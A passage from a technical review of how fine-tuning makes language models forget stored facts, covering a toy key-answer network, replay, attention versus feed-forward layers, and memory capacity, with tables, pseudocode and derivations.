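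The larger models lost somewhat less. Facts that a model answered correctly only under some prompts, which the table calls partly known, suffered more in every case:

| Model | Highly known facts after training with unknown facts | Highly known facts after training without them | Partly known facts, before and after training with unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 96% | 64% → 43% |
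| Qwen2.5-7B | 85–86% | 95–97% | 68% → 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85–86% | 95–97% | 63% → 45% |

This pattern makes sense if a model forgets a fact when a competing answer becomes more likely than the right one, because a smaller change is enough when the margin is small. The one exception was facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B never gave as its first answer but still produced occasionally. Accuracy on these fell from about 16% to below 5% when the model trained only on highly known facts, and hardly changed when the training data included unknown ones. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that training only on highly known facts tunes recall to well-established facts at the expense of weakly known ones.

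Ordinary fine-tuning data can have a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset that teaches models to follow instructions and contains facts only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, though only 2.6 points below where it started.

These experiments agree with Zucchet and colleagues that new facts damage old ones and that familiar facts mostly don't, but the timing differs. With 16,000 examples in batches of 16, one pass through Kaplan and colleagues' data takes 1,000 steps, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked only after one or two passes. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the unknown facts. In the biography model, most of the damage came within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people.

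The training mix may partly explain this difference. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' examples were facts that the model already knew, and these may have protected the held-out facts, as replay does. Their models also had to learn a question format first, which raised accuracy on the held-out facts and could have masked some early damage. But if large models generally forget after learning new facts rather than before, a toy network that reproduces the sudden early collapse would describe Zucchet and colleagues' transformer well, but the models people fine-tune less well.

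## The toy network: 8,192 random pairs and 256 hidden units

Zucchet and colleagues built the toy network to test whether a feed-forward memory without attention layers would forget in the same way as their transformer. The network takes a random vector that stands for a name, rather than text, passes it through one hidden layer and picks one of 30 answers. If it forgets, the damage must be in one of its two layers.

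### Design

Each key is a vector of 64 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to length one. A key gives no information about its answer, so the network has to memorise every pair, much as the transformer had to memorise every invented person. If the 30 answers are equally common, guessing is right 3.3% of the time and the no-knowledge baseline is ln 30, about 3.4.

The network first learns 8,192 pairs, a stage known as pre-training. The learning rate starts at 0.03 and follows a cosine schedule, which lowers it slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Fine-tuning then runs at a small constant learning rate. Most of these settings have a counterpart in the transformer experiment:

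| | Toy network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | 8,192 pairs | 64,000 people with six attributes each |
| Hidden units | 256, in one layer | 2,048 in each of eight layers |
| Pre-training | 16,000 steps, batches of 128 | 16,000 steps, batches of 128 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| New facts, without replay | 32 to 1,024 pairs | 1,000 to 16,000 people |
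| New facts, with replay | 128 pairs | 4,000 people |
| Replay weights | 2 down to 1/512 | 2 down to 1/32 |

The whole experiment fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
old_keys = unit_length(normal(8192, 64))
new_keys = unit_length(normal(n_new, 64))
answers  = unit_length(normal(30, 64))
give every key one of the 30 answers at random

scores(k) = answers · (W2 · relu(W1 · k))    # W1: 256 x 64, W2: 64 x 256

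# pre-training
for t = 0 ... 15999:
    batch = 128 random old pairs
    rate  = 0.03 * (1 + cos(pi * t / 16000)) / 2
    AdamW step on cross_entropy(scores), weight decay 0.01

# fine-tuning
for t = 0 ... 3999:
    batch = 128 random pairs, where each new pair has weight 1
            and each old pair has weight r (r = 0 means no replay)
    AdamW step on cross_entropy(scores), rate 0.001
    record loss and accuracy on the old pairs and on the new pairs
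```

The output layer in this pseudocode is a guess, because Zucchet and colleagues give each answer a random 64-dimensional vector but also describe the task as 30-way classification. The network might output 64 numbers and score each answer by the inner product of those numbers with the answer's vector, as above. Or it might output 30 scores directly, without using the answer vectors. The first version has 32,768 weights and the second has 24,064, not counting biases (constants added to each unit's input).

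Both versions can produce any combination of 30 scores, because 30 random vectors in 64 dimensions are linearly independent. They learn slightly differently. In the first version, a step that raises one answer's score also raises or lowers other scores a little, depending on how the answers' vectors overlap. The difference probably matters little for forgetting, but it matters when comparing the number of stored facts with the number of weights.

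Anyone rebuilding the network also has to choose the initial weights, whether to include biases, the batch size during fine-tuning and the settings of AdamW's running averages. The AdamW settings could affect the early collapse. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, which may be tiny after pre-training. If that average carries over into fine-tuning and the gradients suddenly become much larger, the first steps can overshoot.

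When a gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant value, AdamW's updates overshoot the nominal learning rate by about 10% with the transformer's settings (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95). With the common default of β2 = 0.999, they would grow to more than six times the nominal rate after about a dozen steps. Some of the sudden damage would then come from the optimiser rather than from how the memory stores facts. Resetting AdamW's running averages before fine-tuning would be an easy way to check this.

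### How often the network sees each pair

Pre-training draws 16,000 batches of 128, or 2,048,000 examples, so each of the 8,192 old pairs appears about 250 times. If fine-tuning also uses batches of 128, it draws another 512,000 examples. Without replay, each new pair then appears about 16,000 times when there are 32 new pairs, 4,000 times when there are 128, and 500 times when there are 1,024.

The toy network's new facts got more repetition, relative to its old ones, than the transformer's did. The toy network's fine-tuning took a quarter as many steps as its pre-training, and the transformer's fine-tuning plots cover about the same fraction. With 4,000 new people, each new person appeared in the transformer's fine-tuning about four times as many times as each old person had in pre-training. With 128 new pairs, the toy network's ratio is 16. Much of a toy run therefore comes after the network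 has had ample opportunity to learn the new pairs, so the early steps are the better place to look for a collapse that comes before learning.

A replay weight is how often each old pair is sampled relative to each new pair. The toy network has 64 old pairs for every new one in the replay runs, so a weight of 1 would make 64/65 of the samples old, or 98.5%.

Zucchet and colleagues list the transformer's replay weights among their hyperparameters, but the toy network's appear only in the plot legends. These weights, none of which is 1, work out as follows over 4,000 steps with batches of 128:

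| Replay weight | Share of samples that are old | Times the network sees each old pair | Times it sees each new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2% | 62 | 31 |
| 1/2 | 97.0% | 61 | 121 |
| 1/8 | 88.9% | 56 | 444 |
| 1/32 | 66.7% | 42 | 1,333 |
| 1/128 | 33.3% | 21 | 2,667 |
| 1/512 | 11.1% | 7 | 3,556 |

At the heaviest replay setting, a batch contains about one new pair on average. At the lightest, any particular old pair appears only about once in 580 steps, and between appearances only the other replayed pairs can protect it. The toy experiment also tests lighter replay than the transformer experiment, whose lightest setting made a third of the data old, which corresponds to a weight of 1/128 here.

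### Three experiments and their counterparts

In one experiment, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 new pairs without replay. This mirrors the runs in which the transformer lost what it had learned about the old people within a few hundred steps, and lost more when there were more new people. They plotted the same measures for both models and considered the behaviour qualitatively similar, but they don't state in words how fast or how far the toy network's performance fell.

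The lowest mark on the plot's scale for accuracy on the old pairs is 40%, so even the worst run stayed far above the 3.3% expected from guessing. The transformer's scale goes down to zero, which suggests that its accuracy fell further. That would be expected, since the number of new people was 1.6% to 25% of the number of old ones, compared with 0.4% to 12.5% for the toy network's pairs.

The scale for the loss on new pairs reaches 10, well above the no-knowledge baseline of 3.4. This suggests that the toy network, like the transformer when asked about strangers, starts fine-tuning with confident wrong answers. Pre-training doesn't teach the network to be unsure about an unfamiliar key, because every training key has a right answer and the loss rewards certainty.

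The replay experiment used 128 new pairs and the six weights in the table. In the transformer, replay kept accuracy on previously learned people at roughly 94% or above. The corresponding scale for the toy network goes down to 70%, but the toy runs include much lighter replay, so the lower figure doesn't show that replay works less well there. The worst run without replay may have had far more than 128 new pairs, so the difference between 40% and 70% doesn't measure the benefit of replay either. Comparing the replay runs with the run on 128 new pairs alone would give a fair estimate.

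In the remaining experiment, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the toy network on pairs it had already seen. They report only that it again behaved qualitatively like the transformer, which kept its knowledge of celebrities while learning more about rarer people. They don't mention whether some of the toy network's old pairs were rarer than others in pre-training. This matters because if the network already answers a pair correctly and confidently, there is almost no error to correct, and plain gradient descent would hardly change the weights. The experiment tests the explanation properly only if the network still has a lot to learn about the fine-tuning pairs.

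### Two routes from a new pair to an old one

In Kaplan and colleagues' linear memory, the overlap between two keys determines how much of the disturbance from storing a new fact reaches an old one. The toy network has two trained layers, and a different overlap matters in each.

Suppose the network scores the 30 answers directly, has no biases and learns by plain gradient descent. For a key k, it computes

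h = ReLU(W₁k), s = W₂h,

where h is the hidden vector and s the list of scores. Let e be the error on a new pair, meaning a 1 in the position of the right answer minus the list of predicted probabilities. A step with learning rate η adds the outer product η e h_newᵀ to the output matrix. At an old key, this changes the scores by

η e (h_new · h_old).

The same step also changes the first matrix. The network passes the error back through W₂ and sets it to zero for every hidden unit that was inactive for the new key. Call the result g. The first matrix then changes by η g k_newᵀ, and the hidden units' inputs for the old key change by

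η g (k_new · k_old).

Palit and colleagues derive the corresponding expressions for their normalised memory. In both networks, the overlap between the original keys determines the damage done through the first layer, and the overlap between hidden vectors determines the damage done through the second.

The first of these overlaps is small, typically about 0.125 in magnitude, and is as often negative as positive, so the effects of many new pairs partly cancel. A new pair's step also affects an old pair only through hidden units that are active for both keys. In an untrained network, each unit is active for about half of all keys, so an old key activates about 128 of the 256 units, and the new pair's step changes only about 64 of those.

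Hidden vectors overlap much more than the keys do. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the inner product of two hidden vectors can't be negative, and it is zero only if no unit is active for both keys.

### Why keys at right angles stop being at right angles

We can calculate this overlap for a network with random, normally distributed weights and no biases. A hidden unit computes the inner product of its weights with each key. For two keys of length one at right angles to each other, these inner products, a and b, are independent draws from the same normal distribution. We can set its variance to 1 without affecting the angle between the hidden vectors.

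ReLU(a) is zero half the time. Its average is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the average of its square is 1/2. Since a and b are independent, the average of ReLU(a) × ReLU(b) is the product of the two averages, or 1/(2π). Each unit therefore contributes 1/(2π) on average to the inner product of the hidden vectors, and 1/2 to the squared length of each. The cosine between them is

(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

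Two keys 90 degrees apart thus produce hidden vectors only about 71 degrees apart. The result is a special case of the arc-cosine kernel, a formula that *Scalable Neural Network Kernels* (2023) credits to Cho and Saul. For ReLU units and keys separated by an angle θ, the cosine between the hidden vectors is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

This formula gives the following overlaps:

| Overlap between keys | Overlap between hidden vectors |
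|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.20 |
| −0.125 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.125 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 |

*To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) points out that the inner products become deterministic only with infinitely many random hidden units, so these values are exact only in that limit. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots the theoretical curve alongside samples from a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units. The toy network has only 256 hidden units. For keys at right angles, the same averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.05 around 0.32, so the approximation is good enough here.

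The hidden vectors overlap because every unit's output is zero or positive, so they all point partly in the same direction, the one in which all units are equally active. On average, about a third of a hidden vector's squared length lies in that direction. The early networks whose hidden units took values between 0 and 1 had the same problem.

A hidden layer's weights determine whether it reduces the overlap between keys, which protects old facts, or increases it, which leaves them more exposed. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, suitable weights reduce an overlap of 0.125 to about 0.002. A random ReLU layer raises the same overlap to 0.38.

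### How the damage adds up

Near the start of pre-training, when the weights are still close to random, a new pair affects old pairs more through the output layer than through the first layer. Through the output layer, it changes the scores at a typical old key by about 32% as much as at its own key, and always in the same direction. Through the first layer, the change is about 6% as large as at its own key, because the key overlap is 0.125 and the keys share about half their active units. Its direction varies from one old pair to another.

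In the earlier example of Zhu's university, the keys overlapped by 0.125, and it took nine Kyoto graduates, all with positive overlaps, to displace Rotterdam. If we replace the keys with hidden vectors of length one that overlap by 0.32, four graduates are enough, and their overlaps are certain to be positive.

However, new Rotterdam graduates would raise Rotterdam's score at Zhu's key in the same way. The output layer's effect on old pairs therefore depends largely on whether the errors on the new pairs cancel when summed. If the new answers and the network's wrong guesses are both evenly spread, the pushes towards different answers nearly balance.

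The new answers can't balance well in the smallest runs. If the answers for 32 new pairs are chosen at random from 30 possibilities, about ten of the possibilities will not occur at all. Fine-tuning then trains the network against these ten answers on every new key, and the shared direction extends this effect to the old keys. About a third of the old pairs have one of those ten answers. With 1,024 new pairs, each answer occurs about 34 times, give or take six, so the imbalance is proportionally much smaller.

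If the toy network, like the transformer, forgets more when it learns more new pairs, the cause is more likely to be interference that varies from one old pair to another. Uneven answers are unlikely to be the main reason. Hidden overlaps vary around 0.32, so learning a new pair pushes an old key more strongly towards the new answer when the two keys happen to be similar. The first layer also changes, by a smaller amount for each new pair, and these changes accumulate as more pairs arrive.

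The same reasoning may explain why fine-tuning on old pairs has a milder effect. Pre-training has already matched the network's average predictions on those pairs to how often each answer occurs. Over a large, representative group of them, the errors should therefore roughly cancel in the shared direction, even if the network gets many individual pairs wrong. Pre-training has not balanced the errors on new pairs in this way.

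AdamW rescales the change to each weight separately, so the result is no longer exactly an outer product. It can also turn small but consistent gradients into steps about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred steps in a consistent direction can move a weight by about 0.1. A common initialisation gives the weights in a layer with 64 inputs a typical size of 0.125, so a few hundred steps are plenty to change what the network does.

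Weight decay can't explain much of the forgetting. In the usual form of AdamW, decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.001 × 0.01 at each fine-tuning step, which shrinks them by about 4% over 4,000 steps. In a network without biases, shrinking all the weights equally would scale every score by the same factor and leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

### What pre-training may do to the overlap

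The hidden overlap of 1/π is for an untrained network. Fine-tuning starts after 16,000 steps of pre-training, which may have raised or lowered the overlap considerably.

If the network has biases, they alone can change the overlap. If each unit becomes active only when its input is at least one standard deviation above average, it responds to 16% of keys, and the same calculation gives an overlap of 0.09 for keys at right angles. With an equal bias in the opposite direction, each unit responds to 84% of keys and the overlap rises to 0.61. Training can also change the directions of the units' weights, which the calculation treats as random.

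Pre-training might reduce the overlap, because separate hidden vectors make it easier to give thousands of keys their own answers. But pre-training only separates the keys it includes, and nothing in it pushes unfamiliar keys away from them. Interference during fine-tuning depends on the overlap between those two groups. Zucchet and colleagues don't report the hidden overlaps. Measuring them just before fine-tuning would take only a few lines of code, and training with one layer frozen would show which route does more damage.

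### Whether the old pairs come back

Zucchet and colleagues mention a partial recovery of old knowledge without replay only for the transformer. They neither report nor rule out such a recovery in the toy network.

The equations give little reason to expect the old pairs to recover. As the network learns the new pairs, their errors shrink and both kinds of interference fade, but no term in either equation reverses the changes already made to the weights. Random later changes might restore an individual old pair. A general recovery would need something that systematically undoes the earlier damage.

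Palit, Zucchet and colleagues tested a related network in which the old facts do recover. When they replaced its normalisation step with ReLU, the old facts collapsed and stayed lost. The keys in that network all shared a common component, unlike the toy network's random keys, so the result doesn't transfer directly to it. But it suggests that the toy network lacks a component the transformer has, since every transformer block normalises its activations and the toy network has only a ReLU between its two matrices.

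## Whether the damage lies in the feed-forward layers

Zucchet and colleagues used the toy network to work out which part of their transformer loses the old facts. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The transformer's attention patterns barely change during fine-tuning.
2. A network with no attention layers forgets in much the same way.
3. Changes in the feed-forward memories are therefore the main cause of the forgetting.

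They present this conclusion cautiously, and rightly so, because the premises leave out the weights that determine what an attention layer writes.

### Where attention looks and what it writes

An attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. (These keys and values are different from the key and value of a stored fact.) The query and key matrices produce a score for each position in the text so far, and softmax turns these scores into the attention pattern. The layer then multiplies the vector at each position by the value matrix, averages the results using the attention pattern as weights, and multiplies the average by the output matrix.

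For a single attention head (one of several such units that work in parallel in each layer), the output is

W_O W_V x̄, where x̄ = Σ w_j x_j.

Here x_j is the vector at position j and w_j is the attention it receives. The query and key matrices affect only the weights w_j. If those weights and the incoming vectors stay the same, x̄ is a fixed key and the product W_O W_V is a linear memory.

To see what fine-tuning can do to this memory, we can treat the product as one trained matrix. Let e be the direction in which the output should move to reduce the loss on a new fact. As in a feed-forward memory, a gradient step on that fact changes the output for an old one by

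η e (x̄_new · x̄_old).

An attention layer can therefore overwrite an old fact while its attention pattern stays exactly the same.

Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an appendix on how attention develops during pre-training. They write that looking at attention patterns ignores the value vectors, and that a position can receive plenty of attention yet contribute nothing if its value vector is zero. They also call the analysis purely correlational.

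The first premise counts against the explanation that fine-tuning made the model stop looking at people's names, because the attention patterns would then have changed. The researchers could have run a stronger test, since they had already built a way to replace or freeze a model's attention patterns during pre-training. Freezing them during fine-tuning would show whether the collapse still happens when the patterns can't change. But the value and output matrices could still change, so this test could not separate their effect from that of the feed-forward layers.

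### What a network without attention can show

This kind of forgetting doesn't require attention, since it occurs in the toy network, which has none. Attention could still contribute to it in a transformer.

The value and output matrices are also large enough to matter. In each layer of the biography model, they together contain about 524,000 weights, a quarter as many as the feed-forward layer. To find out how much of the damage lies in them, we need to intervene on a transformer rather than compare it with a different network.

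### Freezing parts of a pretrained model

Kaplan and colleagues ran such an intervention on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used their usual mixture of highly known and unknown facts, but let only some of the weights change:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
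| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers taught the model almost as many new facts as training everything, and made it forget the same number of old ones. This is much better evidence for the 2025 conclusion than the toy network provides. In a real pretrained language model, changing the feed-forward layers is enough to cause as much forgetting as training everything, even with the attention weights fixed.

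The attention-only run kept most of the old facts but learned almost no new ones, so it doesn't show whether storing new facts in the attention layers would have displaced old ones. Its held-out accuracy of 93.1% is almost the same as the 93% peak that ordinary training reached before the model learned the unknown facts. The run therefore looks like ordinary training stopped early, after the model has learned the question format.

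Kaplan and colleagues also trained smaller groups of weights. Qwen's feed-forward layers have three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices together produce the hidden activations, and the "down" matrix turns them into the layer's output.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training data | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.6% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Key | 0.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
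| Value | 0.5% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Output | 0.6% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| Gate and up | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Down | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |

They conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, not on which weights are trained. They call the relationship monotone, but the query-only and value-only runs kept fewer old facts than the down-only run despite learning far fewer new ones. Those two runs also had the lowest accuracy on the known facts in their own training data, so they had probably not fully learned the question format. Allowing for this, forgetting does increase with the number of new facts learned.

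If Kaplan and colleagues are right, the feed-forward layers do the damage because this model most easily puts new facts there, not because the facts already there are especially fragile. One way to check is to train the attention layers alone until they have learned as many new facts as the feed-forward layers did, then compare how much the model forgot in each case. That might require a higher learning rate or longer training. The researchers chose their learning rate partly by how quickly the model learned unknown facts, but they used the same setup for the freezing runs.

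The results for separate matrices also complicate the idea that a feed-forward layer's last matrix is a linear memory with fixed keys. When only that matrix could change, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts. It learned 24.2% when only the other two could change, and 94.1% when all three could. Ordinary fine-tuning in this model evidently changes the keys as well as the values stored under them.

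One passage in their appendices appears to contradict this, stating that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting and that only training a single attention matrix does. But in both sets of results, training the whole attention block preserved more old facts than any other partial run. I'd trust the measurements over the passage.

Attention-only training also limited forgetting on Alpaca, a more ordinary dataset. The model's accuracy on held-out facts ended 0.9 points below the highest reached in any run, compared with 7.4 points when all weights could change. However, it followed instructions slightly less well. Its answers won 47.2% of comparisons scored by a judging model, compared with 50.5% after full training and 38.8% before fine-tuning.

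It is less clear that the result applies to the biography model, which collapsed before it had learned much about the new people. Training only the attention layers of that model might damage the old facts without teaching it anything new.

### A transformer that stores its facts in attention

One of the transformers that Palit and colleagues trained has eight attention layers and no feed-forward layers. It learned six attributes for each of 4,000 invented people and recalled them perfectly, so attention layers can store facts.

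The feed-forward layers can also lose stored facts. The researchers had split the possible answers into two halves and drawn the answers for 2,000 of the original people from each half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from one half. Recall for the original people with answers from the other half fell to 12% before partly recovering.

If forgetting in a network without attention suggests that the feed-forward layers are to blame, as the second premise of the 2025 argument holds, then forgetting in a network without feed-forward layers should suggest that attention is to blame. Both results make more sense if any weights that store associations can lose them.

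To find out which weights were responsible, Palit and colleagues took the model at the low point of its recall and reset one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. They then measured how much of the common shift disappeared. The common shift is the part of the change in the old facts' hidden vectors that is the same for all of them (here, for all facts about the same attribute), and it was the main cause of the collapse. They repeated the test on a transformer that did have feed-forward layers:

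| Weights reset | Share of the common shift, attention-only transformer | Share of the common shift, transformer with feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output | 84% | 47% |
| Feed-forward | – | 46% |
| Attention query and key | 11% | 3% |
| Input embedding | 2% | under 2% |
| Normalisation | 1% | under 2% |

The query and key weights account for little of the shift in either model, which agrees with the first premise, that fine-tuning hardly changes attention patterns. But in the second transformer, the value and output weights account for as much of the shift as the feed-forward weights, though there are only a quarter as many of them. That model has the same number of layers, attention heads and hidden units as the biography model of 2025, and Zucchet is an author of both papers.

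This doesn't prove that attention caused half the forgetting in the earlier experiment. The percentages describe only the common shift. The transformer with feed-forward layers also lost recall through changes specific to each fact, and the researchers did not divide up that loss in the same way. The new people's answers also came from only half of the possible answers, which helped to create the shift, whereas in 2025 the new and old people drew their answers from the same lists.

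Attention accounts for half of the shift in one transformer but learns almost no facts in Qwen. These two results may concern different kinds of learning. The common shift reflects what the new facts share, such as the range of their answers. All the training examples also share the question format, which Qwen's attention layers learned well. The value and output weights might therefore learn shared features quickly, while the feed-forward layers learn most of the individual facts. Resetting each group of weights and measuring the fact-specific changes would help test this guess.

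### When attention hides a fact

The toy network receives each key in full, so it can't fail by attending too little to a name. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) had already analysed that failure in a transformer with one attention head and no feed-forward layer.

The model reads two tokens: a subject s, such as a person's name, and a question token q, which indicates what the question is about. Each token has a fixed vector φ at right angles to all the others. The model learns a value matrix W_V, which stores the facts, and a combined query-key matrix, which sets the attention weights w_s and w_q. The list of answer scores is

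w_s W_V φ(s) + w_q W_V φ(q), with w_s + w_q = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues define the factual salience of a fact with answer a as

φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s).

A fact's salience is the score that the stored weights give the right answer based on the subject alone. It is the same as the score of a stored fact in the linear memory, with φ(s) as the key. Salience provably increases as the model sees the fact during pre-training.

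Suppose the question token gives the most common university a score of 2 and every other university 0, and that people's names add nothing to the common university's score. One person's true university has a salience of 8 and another's has 3. If the model divides its attention equally between name and question, the right answers score 4 and 1.5 and the common university scores 1, so the model gets both people right. If attention to the name drops to 0.25, the right answers score 2 and 0.75 while the common university scores 1.5. The model now gets the second person wrong, although the value matrix has not changed.

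Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, a model can recall every stored fact when it attends equally to both tokens, yet fail to recall some of them with other attention weights. It fails to recall a fact when its attention to the subject falls below a constant divided by the fact's salience, so recall fails most easily for little-known facts.

They also show that fine-tuning can produce this imbalance. If the subject provides only weak evidence for the right answer, the model can reduce its loss by relying more on the question, which at least favours plausible answers. For example, it might learn to answer "actor" when asked about someone's occupation. Training on low-salience facts strengthens this shortcut, and training on high-salience facts weakens it.

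In a simulation, fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least common ones. The model had seen all the facts in pre-training and could recall them in their original format, so new knowledge did not cause the gap, which shrank with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the better-known half of a question set also gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the lesser-known half, by 7% on MMLU (a broad exam-style test), 6% on PopQA and 4% on EntityQuestions (two sets of factual questions).

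This mechanism probably doesn't explain the collapse in the biography model, because it would have changed the attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues found to be stable. It also seems to have had little effect in Qwen. Half the training data in the attention-only run was unknown facts, which should encourage the shortcut, but held-out accuracy ended only 2.7 points below that of the run without unknown facts. But the test used highly known facts, which are the hardest to hide, and the known half of the training data should have counteracted the shortcut.

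The theory also fits poorly with the results for the least-known facts that Kaplan and colleagues tested. It implies that fine-tuning on well-known facts works better even when the aim is to recall little-known ones. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, training only on highly known facts made the model worse at recalling the least-known ones, and adding unknown facts to the data largely prevented this loss.

### Attention that learns to use a frozen memory

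Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, go further and freeze the memory. Their model must infer a relation from examples and then use it to look up a fact. A prompt might pair Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, then end with Marie Curie. Neither the relation (nationality) nor the answer appears in the prompt.

The model has one attention head followed by a feed-forward layer whose hidden units square their inputs. The researchers set the feed-forward weights by hand so that the layer stores triplets of subject, relation and answer. When the layer receives the sum of the vectors for any two members of a triplet, it returns the third. The layer needs three hidden units for each possible pair of subject and answer, or 192 units for eight subjects and eight answers.

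Only the attention weights change during fine-tuning. The model predicts the relation and then the answer, and the training data supplies both. Without the relation as an intermediate step, this restricted model could not exceed one-third accuracy.

The hardest part is to tell the right relation from one that swaps the two example answers, which here would link Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. Let w₁ and w₂ be the attention on the first subject and its answer, and w₃ and w₄ the attention on the second pair. Because the hidden units square their inputs, the right relation scores

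(w₁ + w₂)² + (w₃ + w₄)²

and the swapped one scores

(w₁ + w₄)² + (w₃ + w₂)²,

apart from a term that both share. The difference between them is

2(w₁ − w₃)(w₂ − w₄).

If all four attention weights are 0.25, both relations score 0.5, so they tie. If the tokens in the first pair get 0.4 each and those in the second get 0.1 each, the right relation scores 0.68 and the swapped one still scores 0.5. The model therefore has to attend equally within each pair but unequally between pairs.

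Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds a solution of this kind. In a small case with three subjects, training first leads to equal attention on all four tokens, which leaves the two relations tied. A small random change to the weights then breaks the tie, and further training produces the pairwise pattern. For n subjects and n answers, they prove that the model reaches at least 99% accuracy with high probability, and that the number of training examples it needs grows only as a power of log n. The proof assumes that two example pairs never fit more than one relation and uses a low softmax temperature, which magnifies differences between scores.

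In their experiments, the model could often identify the relation accurately from eight training examples, and it then gave the right answer every time. They also trained the feed-forward layer on 512 facts, covering eight subjects and 64 relations, instead of setting its weights by hand. When they froze this layer and trained the attention weights, the same pairwise pattern appeared.

Huang and colleagues study how a model gains access to stored facts, not how it loses that access, and they acknowledge that their results depend on a simplified architecture and a specially constructed memory. Still, their model's memory holds every fact the task requires from the start, and the model fails at first but succeeds after a few examples, with its memory unchanged. It seems possible that fine-tuning could do the reverse by disturbing the attention weights, making many facts unavailable at once.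 A few examples might then restore access to them all, which would make the forgetting spurious.

A transformer can ignore the name in a question and give a common answer, or retrieve the wrong fact about the right person, such as Zhu's birthplace when the question is about his university. It can also learn a fact from ordinary text and fail to produce it in response to a question. The toy network of 2025 can't fail in these ways because each of its keys stands for a whole fact, so it never has to combine a name with a question.

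These failures may matter more in practice than in the experiment the toy network was built to explain. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies in the same format as its pre-training data, so its attention layers had little new to learn. People often fine-tune language models to use a different format, for instance to answer questions, and this is likely to change the attention weights more.

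## How many facts such a memory can hold, and whether forgetting means it is full

A network might forget old facts because it has no room left for new ones. In that case, no set of weights could hold both, and any training method would lose some facts. McCloskey and Cohen could rule this out for their network in 1989, because it learned both word lists when training alternated between them. For the toy network and the biography transformer, we can compare the information in their facts with the amount that networks of their size can store.

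### Counting facts in bits

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of 30 answers takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Nichani and colleagues prove that a memory needs at least

N log₂ M bits

to recall N facts perfectly, if each answer is an independent and equally likely choice among M. Their argument treats the weights as a message. The training process sees all the answers and writes down B bits, and those bits can convey at most B / log₂ M independent answers. For the remaining facts, the memory can only guess. The keys don't count towards the total, because the proof treats them as already known.

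Computers usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, so this limit would let even a small network hold many facts, though a memory may not be able to use all of that space.

### Why a matrix can hold more facts than it has dimensions

If the keys are at right angles to one another, a linear memory with d dimensions holds at most d facts. Nichani and colleagues show that random keys allow far more. With high probability, N facts fit if the number of weights, d², exceeds N times some power of log N. The theorem assumes that the keys and answers are random vectors of length one and that no two facts share an answer.

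The proof uses the memory W = Σ u kᵀ, the sum of the facts' outer products. At a stored key, the margin between the right answer and any particular wrong one averages 1, because the other facts' contributions average zero. Those contributions still add noise, and the variance of the margin is about

2/d + 2N/d².

Each other fact adds only 2/d² because its effect depends on two small random overlaps, one between the keys and one between the answer vectors.

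With 10,000 facts and 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of the margin is 0.15. A wrong answer wins only if the margin falls nearly seven standard deviations below its average. There are about 100 million combinations of a fact and a wrong answer, but if the noise were normally distributed, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 1,000. The matrix therefore holds ten times as many facts as it has dimensions. (The proof relies on a more cautious bound for the noise, which is why it needs the power of log N.)

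The argument fails when many facts share an answer. If another fact has either the right answer or the competing one, its interference is scaled down only by the overlap between keys, so it adds about 1/d to the variance of the margin rather than 2/d². The toy network has 8,192 facts, 64 dimensions and 30 answers, so about 550 facts have either the right answer or a given competing one. The margin would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5 and an average of 1, so a linear memory written this way would be nearly useless for the toy task.

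### What a hidden layer adds

Nichani and colleagues avoid this limit by using a hidden layer, which shrinks the key overlaps. The remaining noise comes mainly from having a finite number of hidden units, m, and its variance is proportional to N/(md). The number of facts the memory can hold is therefore roughly proportional to its number of weights, even when many facts share an answer. The proof assumes a polynomial nonlinearity instead of ReLU.

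They also trained ReLU networks on a task very similar to the toy network's, with random keys and 32 possible answers. They trained each network for 16,384 steps and searched for the largest set of facts on which its accuracy reached 99%. The size of this set grew in proportion to md. When each of the N facts had its own answer, the required md grew as N log N, as we'd expect from counting bits, since each answer is then one of N possibilities.

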